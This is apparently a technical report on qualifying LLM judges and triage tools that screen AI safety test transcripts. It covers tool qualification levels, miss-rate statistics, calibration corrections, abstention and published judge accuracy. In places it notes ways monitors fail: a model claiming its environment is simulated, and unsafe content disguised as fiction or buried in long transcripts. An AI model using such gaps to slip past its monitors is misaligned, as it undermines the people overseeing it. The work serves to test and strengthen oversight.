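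The draft of ISO 22440 includes an Annex C on the classification and qualification of AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, workshop slides from June 2026 by a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. A joint working group of experts on AI and functional safety is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Voting on the committee draft of its worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is final, a project can take ideas from Annex C but cannot claim conformity with a published rule.

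Carmakers have a published document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, but it mostly concerns AI inside the vehicle. Its scope, reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, expressly excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Clause 15 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) does address confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models, but it covers a tool because of what it helps to build, whether or not the tool itself contains a model. An AI judge that tests a car's pedestrian detector could fall under clause 15 as a supporting tool, but the document has no specific guidance for tools that are themselves trained models.

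According to Validas, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the tool confidence approach of ISO 26262, so the judge is classified using TI, TD and TCL. The document's structure may soon change, as ISO (2026) listed proposals in February 2026 for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

### Do impact-based levels fit learned tools?

Whether drafts such as Annex C need special levels for AI depends on what a level measures, which is disputed. On one view, a level reflects the damage an error could do, so the technology is irrelevant. If a tool misses an unsafe transcript and nobody reads it, the harm is the same whether a coding mistake or a badly trained model caused the miss. Validas takes this view in practice and says teams can apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI tools and agents that develop or verify systems. EASA's recommendation, which emphasizes risk and reliance,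 is compatible with this view.

This view makes practical sense because a rule tied to a technology has to be rewritten whenever the technology changes, and it leads to arguments about borderline cases. For example, a static analyser might use fixed rules to find possible bugs and a small trained model to rank them. If a stricter rule applied only to "AI tools", the analyser's vendor would have a reason not to call it one.

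The opposing view is that the light demands on verification tools were reasonable only for conventional software. Testing a tool only from the outside, as TQL-5 allows, can be enough for a program that follows written rules. If a coverage analyser handles a certain kind of loop correctly in a test, it will normally handle similar loops correctly. Any fault recurs under the same conditions, so the vendor can describe it and users can avoid it.

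Learned tools weaken both inferences. EASA notes that the performance of learned systems depends heavily on training and operational data, and that requirements may not fully describe their behaviour. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, AI models are often deterministic, but their output can look probabilistic in a complex environment. Even a judge model with frozen weights may therefore score a slightly reworded transcript differently, for reasons nobody can explain.

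TR 5469 gives this position some formal support. Its example scheme classifies AI by usage and technology. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models usually belong to class II or III. The scheme has separate usage levels, B1 and B2, for AI used only during development, for instance in an offline support tool. As with AI in the safety function itself, no suitable methods are known for class III technology at these levels, so its limited role does not compensate for the lack of a way to verify it. However, the scheme is only an example in an informative report, and it does not assign tool qualification levels.

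Suppose a judge labels each of the 20,000 conversations safe or unsafe, and a second program computes the judge's accuracy by comparing its labels with reference labels. Nobody checks either program's output, so both need TQL-5. Validas describes how to qualify the second program. Testers define accuracy in terms of the counts of true and false positives and negatives, then write test cases for different combinations of those counts, including those where a count is zero. Because accuracy has an exact formula, a modest set of tests can show whether the program computes it correctly.

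No such formula exists for "unsafe". A developer might require the judge to flag any conversation containing instructions for a cyberattack, then test it on 50 obvious examples and find that it flags them all. This could be documented as a completed test against the operational requirements, but at 95 per cent confidence the judge could still miss nearly 6 per cent of similar conversations. The test gives even less assurance about attacks disguised as fiction or spread over many messages. The two programs would have the same level and similar paperwork, but the grounds for trusting them would be very different.

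A supporter of impact-based levels can reply that the developer has done TQL-5 badly, because a requirement should fail validation if it specifies no miss rate and is tested only on obvious cases. The reply is strong, but it depends on the assessor knowing to ask for a miss rate.

The anomalies that Santhanam and colleagues found in coverage analysers suggest that the assumption of few faults was already optimistic for conventional tools. Those analysers did have the advantage that engineers could describe many of their faults precisely.

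Raising the judge to TQL-4 would not fix the weakness. TQL-4 requires a full description of the tool's functions, but even if the developer could write one, it would not show how many unsafe conversations the judge misses. The higher aviation levels require more evidence about how a tool was developed, when a learned tool mainly needs better evidence about how well it performs. ISO 26262 has a milder form of the same problem. It may put the judge at TCL3, but the preferred validation method is again to test the tool against requirements the user writes.

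The impact-based side is therefore right that a tool's level should depend on what an error would do, though its opponents are right that learned tools need different evidence. A project can keep one impact-based scale for all tools and add separate evidence requirements for learned tools at every level, including TQL-5. The two-way scheme in TR 5469 already points in this direction. An LLM judge could plausibly count as class II if the developer can measure its miss rate on representative cases, and as class III otherwise.

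### When the tested system has no integrity level

Classification under criterion 2 also depends on the criticality of the product the tool checks. A general-purpose AI system has no counterpart to aviation's software levels or the automotive ASIL. The same model may draft birthday greetings for one customer and operate industrial equipment for another, and its developer may not know about either use.

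The missing table is only part of the difficulty. TR 5469 points out that vague specifications make it hard even to define a tolerable level of safety, because the safety function itself depends on the specification. ISO/PAS 8800 avoids the problem by leaving hazard analysis to the wider vehicle project, but a developer of a general-purpose model has no vehicle to refer to.

The gap has a limited effect on a tool's formal level, because the product's criticality affects the TQL only under criteria 1 and 2 and never affects the TCL. The gap matters more when someone has to decide what miss rate is acceptable, because that decision requires some idea of the harm a miss could cause.

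One possible stand-in is the most demanding known use of the model. A company that builds a model into an aircraft or a car can apply that product's level to the tools that test the model. This works well for that company, but the model's original developer tests it before most uses exist. The developer could instead assume the highest level throughout. That is simple and cautious, and it does not raise the level of tools under criterion 3, but it would treat a test for flattery as strictly as a test for help with a chemical weapon.

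Existing AI scales are poor substitutes for tool qualification levels because they mostly measure something else. EASA's AI levels run from 0 to 3 and describe how much the system does relative to its human user, so a Level 1 assistant could still inform a decision with catastrophic consequences. The usage levels in TR 5469 also concern the AI's role in or around a safety function. The EU AI Act's risk tiers come closer to measuring harm, but they depend largely on intended use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

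The most workable substitute is to rate the behaviour under test instead of the model. The developer can adapt the FDA's idea of decision consequence by asking how severe and how likely the harm would be if the tool wrongly reported that the behaviour was absent. Tests of the same model can then have different ratings.

Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 transcripts test whether the system would help to attack a power grid, and the other 18,000 test whether it flatters users. The developer could treat the first group as equivalent to level A, set a very low limit on the miss rate for it, and perhaps have people read all 2,000. A higher limit could be acceptable for the flattery transcripts. The triage tool might still need only TQL-5 for both groups, but its operational requirements would differ between them.

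This leaves open who makes the rating. In aviation, the applicant has to convince a certification authority. A developer that rates its own tests has an incentive to choose a low rating, which means less evidence to collect and fewer transcripts to read. It should at least write down the ratings before it sees the results, so that an outside reviewer can challenge them.

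## What evidence would qualify a learned tool?

The most important evidence for qualifying a learned tool is its measured miss rate. The test has to cover cases like those the tool will handle in practice, with the same model, prompt and settings. Of the four qualification methods in ISO 26262, only validation measures this rate directly. The other three can provide supporting evidence, though each shows less about a trained model than about a conventional program.

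### History of use

Past use can show that a triage tool rarely crashes and always returns a readable label. It can also give a good estimate of the false alarm rate, but it doesn't reveal misses unless someone also reads the transcripts the tool closed.

A developer can fix this by having people read a random sample of the closed transcripts on every project. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 19,500 and find nothing unsafe. At 95 per cent confidence, up to about 57 of the closed transcripts could still be unsafe. If reviewers confirmed 80 of the flags as genuine, 57 misses would mean a miss rate of 42 per cent, so one clean sample is weak evidence. After ten such projects, the upper limit on total misses would still be about 57, but there would be 800 genuine flags, so the upper limit on the miss rate would fall to about 7 per cent.

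The ten projects count as one record only if the tool and the kind of transcript stayed the same. Tan notes that such statistical guarantees hold only for the configuration that produced the data. EASA warns in its Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) that a model reused outside its training domain can perform poorly. A long record on customer-service chats is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on cybersecurity tests.

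### Review of the development process

An assessor of a conventional tool can read the vendor's plans, design reviews and test records. A tool built on an LLM has two development processes, because a supplier trains the model and the tool's developer then writes the prompt, chooses the settings and labels the test cases.

The assessor can rarely see much of the supplier's work. EASA's paper covers machine learning in aviation products, but its rules for bought-in models show the problem. A company may rely on the supplier's documents to meet objectives on matters such as the training results and the stability of the learning algorithm. If the documents are inadequate, the company has to meet those objectives itself, which the user of a hosted LLM cannot do. EASA also wants companies to deactivate a bought-in model's unused functions. A developer can restrict an LLM's output to "flag" or "close",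 but can't remove everything else the model learned to do.

Assessors can review the developer's own work, where many avoidable mistakes happen. EASA requires that the test data share no data point with the training data or with the validation data, which developers use to compare versions during development. It adds that improving a model after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set. Likewise, if a developer rewrites a prompt to catch unsafe transcripts that the tool missed, those transcripts can no longer serve as an independent test. An assessor can check for this by comparing the dates of prompt changes and test runs.

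### Development to a safety standard

Learning assurance, a concept from EASA, is the nearest thing to a safety standard for trained models. It covers the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements. The model must also generalise, which means performing about as well on new data as it did in development, and be robust under adverse conditions.

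EASA arranges the work in a W shape. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the model:

1. Engineers write requirements and define the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions the model must handle.
2. They collect and label data, and set part of it aside for the final test.
3. They train the model and verify it on the test data.
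4. They convert it to the form that will run in service and verify it again, since conversion can change its behaviour.
5. They check that the test data covered the whole domain, then verify the finished component against its requirements.

One objective is to establish a mathematical limit on the gap between the error measured in development and the error in service. A classic result gives this limit as √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]. Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the limit fails, and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern that type of model can fit. With d at 1 million, N at 10 million and δ at 0.05, the error in service could exceed the measured error by 55 percentage points. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large models. It allows limits derived from testing instead, which do not depend on the model's complexity but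 require a large test set.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports the criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all. This criticism matters less for a triage tool than for an aircraft component, because the tool's user most needs empirical evidence about misses.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is also writing an industry standard, ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments in SAE's first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, so that target has slipped.

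The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it will apply only up to software level C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. LLMs mostly fall outside this scope because they learn largely from unlabelled text and often from reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The standard also applies only to aircraft and air traffic systems, not to the tools that check them. EASA's Issue 02 left any link to DO-330 for a later issue, and raised it only for models that approximate engineering simulations.

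A developer could still borrow the method. They could apply most of the W-shaped process to a small classifier trained in-house on labelled transcripts, but little more than the final tests to an LLM from a supplier.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes development processes over evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, statistical confidence and the effect of small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The committee's slides describe the standard as performance-based, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The FAA's emphasis is more useful for learned tools, since users can test a deployed tool thoroughly even when they know nothing about its training.

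### Tool operational requirements for the triage tool

Validation starts from the tool operational requirements. Of the 20,000 transcripts, 2,000 test for help with attacks on a power grid and 18,000 test for flattery. The core of the requirements for these transcripts might read as follows.

| Item | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended inputs | Complete English transcripts of up to 30,000 words from text-based tests of one named AI system, including any actions it took |
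| "Unsafe" in attack tests | The system gives information or takes an action that would help someone attack a power grid. Failed attempts count, and so do actions the system describes as part of a simulation |
| "Unsafe" in flattery tests | The system agrees with a plainly false claim, or praises plainly poor work, after the user shows a wish for approval |
| Maximum miss rate | Below 1 per cent in attack tests and below 10 per cent in flattery tests, each at 95 per cent confidence |
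| Maximum false alarm rate | 3 per cent, or about 600 transcripts |
| Abstention | The tool sends a transcript to a person if the transcript is outside the intended inputs, if processing fails, or if repeated runs disagree |
| Configuration | The record states the exact model version, prompt, settings and surrounding software |

The intended inputs correspond to EASA's operational design domain. EASA expects tests to cover every pair of the domain's parameters, because a model may handle long transcripts and coded language separately but fail when they occur together. With ten methods of attack and four ranges of transcript length, the test set needs at least 40 combinations.

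"Unsafe" is the hardest term to define. Tan separates a requirement in ordinary language from the precise version that people approve for checking, and notes that approval does not prove that the two match. Competent experts may also disagree about whether an output meets the requirement. The developer can measure this disagreement by having two people label the same transcripts independently. If they disagree on 5 per cent of them, a test can hardly show a miss rate below 1 per cent until the definition improves. The clause about simulations is there because some of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

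Setting a separate limit for each behaviour keeps a common, mild one from hiding a rare, serious one. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLMs that prepare risk assessments before surgery. Patients who once received the chemotherapy drug bleomycin can suffer severe and often fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthesia, even years later. Because such patients are rare, a tool that overlooked every mention of bleomycin could still have an excellent average score.

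### Variation between runs and between wordings

The same LLM can return different labels for the same transcript, even under settings meant to make its output deterministic. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, attribute this partly to small numerical effects and the way a server groups requests into batches. They propose comparing only the properties that later steps use. In triage, two runs that both flag a transcript can explain it differently without affecting the process, but if one run flags it and the other closes it, the difference determines whether a person ever reads it.

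Suppose the tool has a 10 per cent chance of closing a certain unsafe transcript each time it reads it. One test run will probably miss the problem, while five independent runs have a 41 per cent chance of revealing it. Repeated runs help find unstable cases, but running thirty transcripts ten times each still tests only thirty cases. If the tool will read each transcript once in service, the miss rate should come from one run per case, chosen in advance, under service conditions. A stricter project could count a case as missed if any of the five runs closes it.

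The tool could also read every transcript three times and flag it if at least one run flags it. If the runs are independent, the chance of closing the unstable transcript falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Repeated runs do not help with a transcript that the tool misses every time, and they could nearly triple the number of false alarms.

The wording of an LLM judge's instructions, or of the transcript it reads, can affect its verdicts. Clegg and colleagues list instability under prompt changes and adversarial phrasing among the known weaknesses of LLM judges. The developer can freeze the instructions, but should first check how much the verdicts depend on their exact wording. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions on 100 unsafe transcripts and keeps the best. Even if every version has a true miss rate of 3 per cent, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one catches all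 100, assuming their errors are independent. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version again on new transcripts.

Nobody can keep the wording of the transcripts constant, and EASA's objectives for trained models suggest two kinds of test for this variation. Stability tests make small changes that should not affect the answer, such as a paraphrase, a spelling mistake or a different layout. Robustness tests use adverse conditions, including inputs outside the intended domain and inputs designed to mislead. For the triage tool, these could include an attack disguised as fiction or buried in 50 pages of harmless conversation, and a system that insists it is in a simulation. The report should give the results for each kind of change separately, because an average could hide a disguise that always gets past the tool.

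### How many unsafe cases a test needs

If the tool's true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all n unsafe cases in a test is (1 − m)^n. If it catches them all, the upper limit on m at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Unsafe cases needed, with no misses |
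|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10 per cent | 29 |
| Miss rate below 1 per cent | 299 |
| Miss rate below 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

A small test is enough to reject a poor tool. One that misses 20 per cent of unsafe transcripts has only about a 0.15 per cent chance of passing the 29-case test. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the developer needs far more cases, 473 if the plan allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. The developer has to fix the number of cases and allowed misses before testing, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable reduces the confidence below 95 per cent.

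Only unsafe cases count towards n. If 0.5 per cent of transcripts are unsafe, people would have to read about 60,000 random transcripts to find 299 unsafe ones, which would take about 5,000 hours at five minutes each. Most developers will therefore have to write unsafe transcripts, provoke them or collect them from earlier incidents. Each method makes the assumptions behind the calculation harder to justify.

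A developer could produce 299 transcripts by rewording ten attack scenarios. If the tool always treats all versions of a scenario alike, the test has only ten independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 26 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Counting scenarios is safer, and the rewordings can be used to test whether the tool's results stay stable when the wording changes.

The test cases have to resemble the unsafe transcripts the tool will meet in service. If 290 of the 299 cases contain blunt instructions and nine contain deception, a perfect score still allows a miss rate of up to 28 per cent for deception. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent for each of ten categories takes 2,990 cases. Cases that the tool found in earlier projects are especially misleading, because it is already known to catch them.

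The label marking each test case as unsafe has to come from a trusted source other than the tool. A second LLM is a doubtful source, because a study of more than 350 language models, cited by Tan, found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different providers. People also mislabel cases, and correcting their mistakes can bias the result. If a project re-examines only the cases the tool appears to have missed and relabels some as harmless, every correction improves the tool's score. Reviewers should settle the labels before the test, or re-examine caught and missed cases together without knowing which are which.

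The calculation is unreliable for rare and novel failures. Suppose 5 per cent of the unsafe transcripts in service show a kind of behaviour that was not in the test, and the tool misses all of them. Its real miss rate is then at least 5 per cent, even if it caught all 2,995 test cases. Testing more cases of the known kinds would not reveal the problem. The claim should therefore name the kinds of behaviour the test covered, and the developer needs another way to find the rest, such as having people read a random sample of the closed transcripts.

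### Correcting the score of an imperfect judge

Developers also use AI judges to estimate how often a system behaves unsafely. The share of transcripts that a judge flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the true rate is t, then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

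true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to AI judges, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula's statistical behaviour, assuming that the calibration cases are independent of the cases under test. The formula's denominator must not be zero, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes that the judge does better than random guessing.

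In the running example, the tool flags 500 of the 20,000 transcripts, or 2.5 per cent. Suppose calibration gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.985. The true rate is then 0.010 / 0.885, or about 1.13 per cent. That means about 226 unsafe transcripts, of which the tool closed 10 per cent, or about 23. Small changes in specificity alter the answer completely:

| Specificity | Estimated unsafe transcripts | Of these, closed unread |
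|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 337 | 34 |
| 0.985 | 226 | 23 |
| 0.980 | 114 | 11 |
| 0.975 | 0 | 0 |

At a specificity of 0.975, false alarms would account for all 500 flags. At 0.970, the formula gives a negative number of unsafe transcripts, so at least one input must be wrong. By contrast, raising the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the estimate by only two or three transcripts.

When unsafe behaviour is rare, the estimate of its rate depends mostly on known-safe cases, but a calibration set also needs enough known-unsafe cases to put an upper limit on the tool's miss rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for dividing the labelling effort between the two. If a tool is right on 985 of 1,000 known-safe transcripts, the 95 per cent interval for its specificity is about 0.977 to 0.993. The estimated number of unsafe transcripts still ranges from roughly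 60 to 390, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an LLM's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the LLM recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get a confidence interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and redrawing the two accuracy figures from their likely ranges. A calibration set of that size would be too small for the transcripts, because with three errors in 94, the specificity could be between about 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers also had to assume that the LLM was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs in the full set.

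*Catching One in Five* (2026), whose title refers to a judge with a sensitivity of about 0.2, discusses the extreme case of a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that without independent human labels, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. It also warns against using a sensitivity measured per type of failure in a formula whose flagged rate counts individual turns of a conversation, because the units don't match.

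*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1. The paper also considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the unsafe rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flagged rate on the full set and on that sample. PPI++ chooses the fraction to reduce the variance, so a poor judge should have little influence on the estimate. However, the labelled sample must represent the transcripts under test, so if 0.5 per cent of those transcripts are unsafe, 1,000 labels will include only about five unsafe cases.

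The triage tool is easier to check because people read every transcript it flags. If 226 transcripts were unsafe and the sensitivity was 0.90, reviewers would find about 203 unsafe transcripts among the 500 flagged. If they find only 80, the calibration figures do not fit this set of transcripts. The developer can also estimate the number of unsafe transcripts without using specificity, by dividing the 80 confirmed cases by the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.80 gives 100 unsafe transcripts, 20 of them missed, as in the original example. This estimate still depends on the sensitivity, which the developer can measure only on transcripts known to be unsafe.

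### Letting the tool abstain

A tool that must always choose between "flag" and "close" will sometimes close a transcript it can barely judge. Abstention lets the tool send such transcripts to a person instead. The developer can then limit the error on the cases the tool decides alone.

Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases that the tool decides, and selective risk is its error rate among those cases. People read the transcripts that the triage tool flags anyway, so only the ones it closes count as decided here. Suppose the tool abstains on 1,500 of the transcripts it would have closed, including 15 of the 20 it would have missed.

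| | No abstention | 1,500 abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts people read | 500 | 2,000 |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 42 hours | 167 hours |
| Closed unread (coverage) | 19,500 (97.5 per cent) | 18,000 (90 per cent) |
| Unsafe among those closed | 20 | 5 |
| Selective risk | 0.10 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Miss rate | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

Selective risk, like overall accuracy, can look reassuring when unsafe cases are rare. Without abstention, it is only 0.10 per cent, even though the tool misses a fifth of the unsafe transcripts. The operational requirements should therefore limit the miss rate, where a miss is an unsafe transcript that the tool closes.

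Some grounds for abstaining are easy to program, such as a transcript in the wrong language or over the length limit. Doubt about the content is harder to detect. Clegg and colleagues propose combining several weighted measures and calling in a person when different evaluators disagree on a critical judgement. This helps only if evaluators tend to disagree where errors occur. Tan argues that developers must calibrate agreement between models against known answers, because models often make the same mistake. If two judges confidently accept the same false claim about a simulation, neither will abstain.

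If the tool produces a score, the developer also has to decide how low it must be before the tool may close a transcript. Choosing the cut-off and testing it on the same cases makes the tool look better than it is, as it does with prompts. The developer can instead choose the cut-off on one set and test it on a fresh set of 299 unsafe cases, or divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among all the cut-offs under consideration. With ten cut-offs, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the developer then needs 528 unsafe cases without a miss at the chosen cut-off to claim a miss rate below 1 per cent. Tan describes published methods that use similar reasoning to keep selective risk below a target at a stated confidence.

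Tan also requires a minimum coverage at a stated confidence, whereas those methods only maximise or report coverage. For the triage tool, the minimum depends on how many transcripts people can read. If reviewers have time for 2,000 of the 20,000 transcripts, the tool must close at least 90 per cent of the full set. Without a minimum, a tool could satisfy any limit on misses by sending every transcript to people.

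## How accurate are AI judges and triage tools in published tests?

None of the main studies from 2025 and 2026 shows a miss rate below 1 per cent, the limit for attack tests in the running example. A few judges caught nearly every unsafe case but also raised many false alarms. Others missed a tenth of the unsafe cases or far more. Several studies report only how often a judge agreed with people, and the miss rate can't be calculated from that alone. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the figures don't show what AI can do now.

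### Studies without a miss rate

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose LLMs as judges, using five prompt styles and 534 cases from eight datasets. The datasets included harmful advice, malicious code, false answers and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The study then ran only the best 12 models on all the cases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, achieved the highest F1 score, 0.96.

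F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, another name for sensitivity. An F1 of 0.96 is consistent with any miss rate from zero to about 8 per cent. F1 also depends on the mix of cases, and these datasets contain similar numbers of positive and negative cases. A judge with precision and recall of 0.96 on an evenly split set has a false alarm rate of 4 per cent. Among the 20,000 transcripts, 100 of them unsafe, it would flag 96 unsafe transcripts and about 796 safe ones, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

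One person labelled all 534 cases, so nobody knows how often a second labeller would have disagreed. Most cases are a single question and answer in English, very unlike a long transcript of an agent at work, and only 34 are jailbreaks. Biskupski and Kleber also found that content filters kept three of OpenAI's models from judging harmful material, and that some other models occasionally refused. A triage tool would have to abstain on transcripts where this happened.

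The evidence is thinner for certifying tools. *LLMs as Judges* tested LLM reviews of assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation, which represents an argument as a tree of goals (claims), strategies (how smaller claims support larger ones) and solutions (evidence). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 960 reviews of four published cases. The researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in those cases, so they could not calculate a miss rate. One assessor scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, following guidelines agreed with a colleague.

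With step-by-step instructions, most reviews scored close to the best mark for informativeness. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reported that the safety case for a painkiller pump gave no evidence for its claim that overinfusion was prevented. The score measures how well a review explains the problems it reports, not whether it reports all of them. The models sometimes failed to list every duplicated element even when told to. The paper classifies this as a form of hallucination, but for tool qualification it counts as a missed detection.

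The four models' own ratings of the cases also hardly agreed, with kappa ranging from −0.16 to 0.15 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The test cases were realistic in form but small, with a few dozen elements each, whereas an air traffic safety case can exceed 500 pages. Researchers could measure how often a tool misses flaws by planting some. If they removed the evidence from 29 claims, one at a time, and the tool flagged every gap, they could claim a miss rate below 10 per cent for that kind of flaw.

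Clegg and colleagues give no error statistics either, because these depend on the model. In their worked example, a judge compares an anaesthetist agent's risk assessment with those of specialist agents and scores the match out of 100. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30 per cent of the score, critical safety items for 30, correctness for 20, and priorities and recommended actions for 10 each.

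If the anaesthetist agent covers eight of ten risks but omits a critical one, that part of its score is limited to 0.4. With full marks elsewhere, the total would still be 76, a "medium" match, so the design also caps the total at 69 after such a miss and calls in a person. If both agents overlook the same risk, neither cap applies and the score can be 100. Statistics depend on the model, so a general paper has good reason to leave them out, but a qualification concerns one exact model and needs them.

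### How 95 per cent agreement can hide a 50 per cent miss rate

Suppose people label 100 transcripts and find 10 unsafe. Two judges then label the same transcripts.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts flagged | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safe transcripts flagged | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Agreement with people | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Miss rate | 50 per cent | 0 per cent |

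Judge A would be dangerous as a triage tool, while judge B would take up a little of reviewers' time. Agreement rates don't show this difference. Kappa shows it somewhat better, but researchers commonly describe a kappa of 0.64 as "substantial" agreement, and a judge with that score can still have a 50 per cent miss rate.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a judge similar to judge A, built on Gemini 3 Flash, with fixed rules that check the exact commands an agent issued. Across more than 2,000 runs, the rules found 27 safety violations. The judge missed 12 of them, or 44 per cent, although it had the full transcripts and the source code of the rules. If these were its only errors, it would still be right in more than 99 per cent of runs. When it also had the server's logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere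 from about 25 to 65 per cent.

A published "false negative rate" can understate the share of unsafe answers a judge misses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a rate of 9.6 per cent for a judge tested on 270 answers, but it divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers. The other published figures imply that about 194 answers were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13 per cent of them. The false alarm rate, reported as 3.7 per cent, is also about 13 per cent when calculated over only the safe answers. Two safety experts labelled the answers, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.69.

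How researchers choose the sample can also hide misses. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 answers that a GPT-4o-mini judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. They agreed with the judge on 93 per cent. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe answers labelled safe, so the judge missed 12 per cent of the 112 unsafe answers in the sample.

The judge's miss rate in normal use would differ from that 12 per cent, because the researchers deliberately avoided a sample dominated by safe answers. Suppose the judge labels 900 of every 1,000 answers safe. If 13 per cent of those are unsafe, as in the sample, it misses 117 unsafe answers. If it catches 99 among the other 100, its miss rate is 54 per cent, even though it agrees with people on 88 per cent of all the answers.

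### Judges of single answers

AI judges differ in whether they mostly miss harm or overreport it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers labelled by a human majority. A classifier trained to recognise harmful answers missed about 3 per cent of them, while three small general-purpose LLMs missed 35, 83 and 94 per cent. The judge that missed 94 per cent still classified 57 per cent of all the answers correctly, and 89 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful, so reviewers who saw only its flags would have found it trustworthy. The miss rates of these small models are weak evidence of how larger ones would perform, but they show why a developer can't assume that any LLM will be an adequate judge.

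The classifier had a low miss rate but also raised false alarms. The published figures imply that about 270 of the answers were harmful and that it flagged about 16 per cent of the harmless ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, on 855 pairs of answers labelled by only one person. In each pair, one answer came from an agent that could draw on stored memories of earlier tasks and the other from an agent that could not. The judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe answers given with memory and 4 of 83 given without it. Its false alarm rate was 17 per cent with memory and 5 per cent without, so a modest change in the material more than tripled the share of safe answers that reviewers would have to check unnecessarily.

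*Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) correctly reports both error rates for its AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three people labelled 375 answers from models that read images as well as text, with the majority deciding each label. The judge agreed with the majority label on 92 per cent of the answers. It missed 19 of 240 unsafe answers (7.9 per cent) and wrongly flagged 12 of 135 safe ones (8.9 per cent).

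The judge counted 233 unsafe answers and people counted 240. The totals are close because the judge's misses and false alarms partly cancel out. That is accurate enough to estimate how often an attack succeeds, which is what the study used the judge for. In triage the errors don't cancel, because a false alarm on one answer doesn't help anyone find an unsafe answer that the judge missed and nobody reads.

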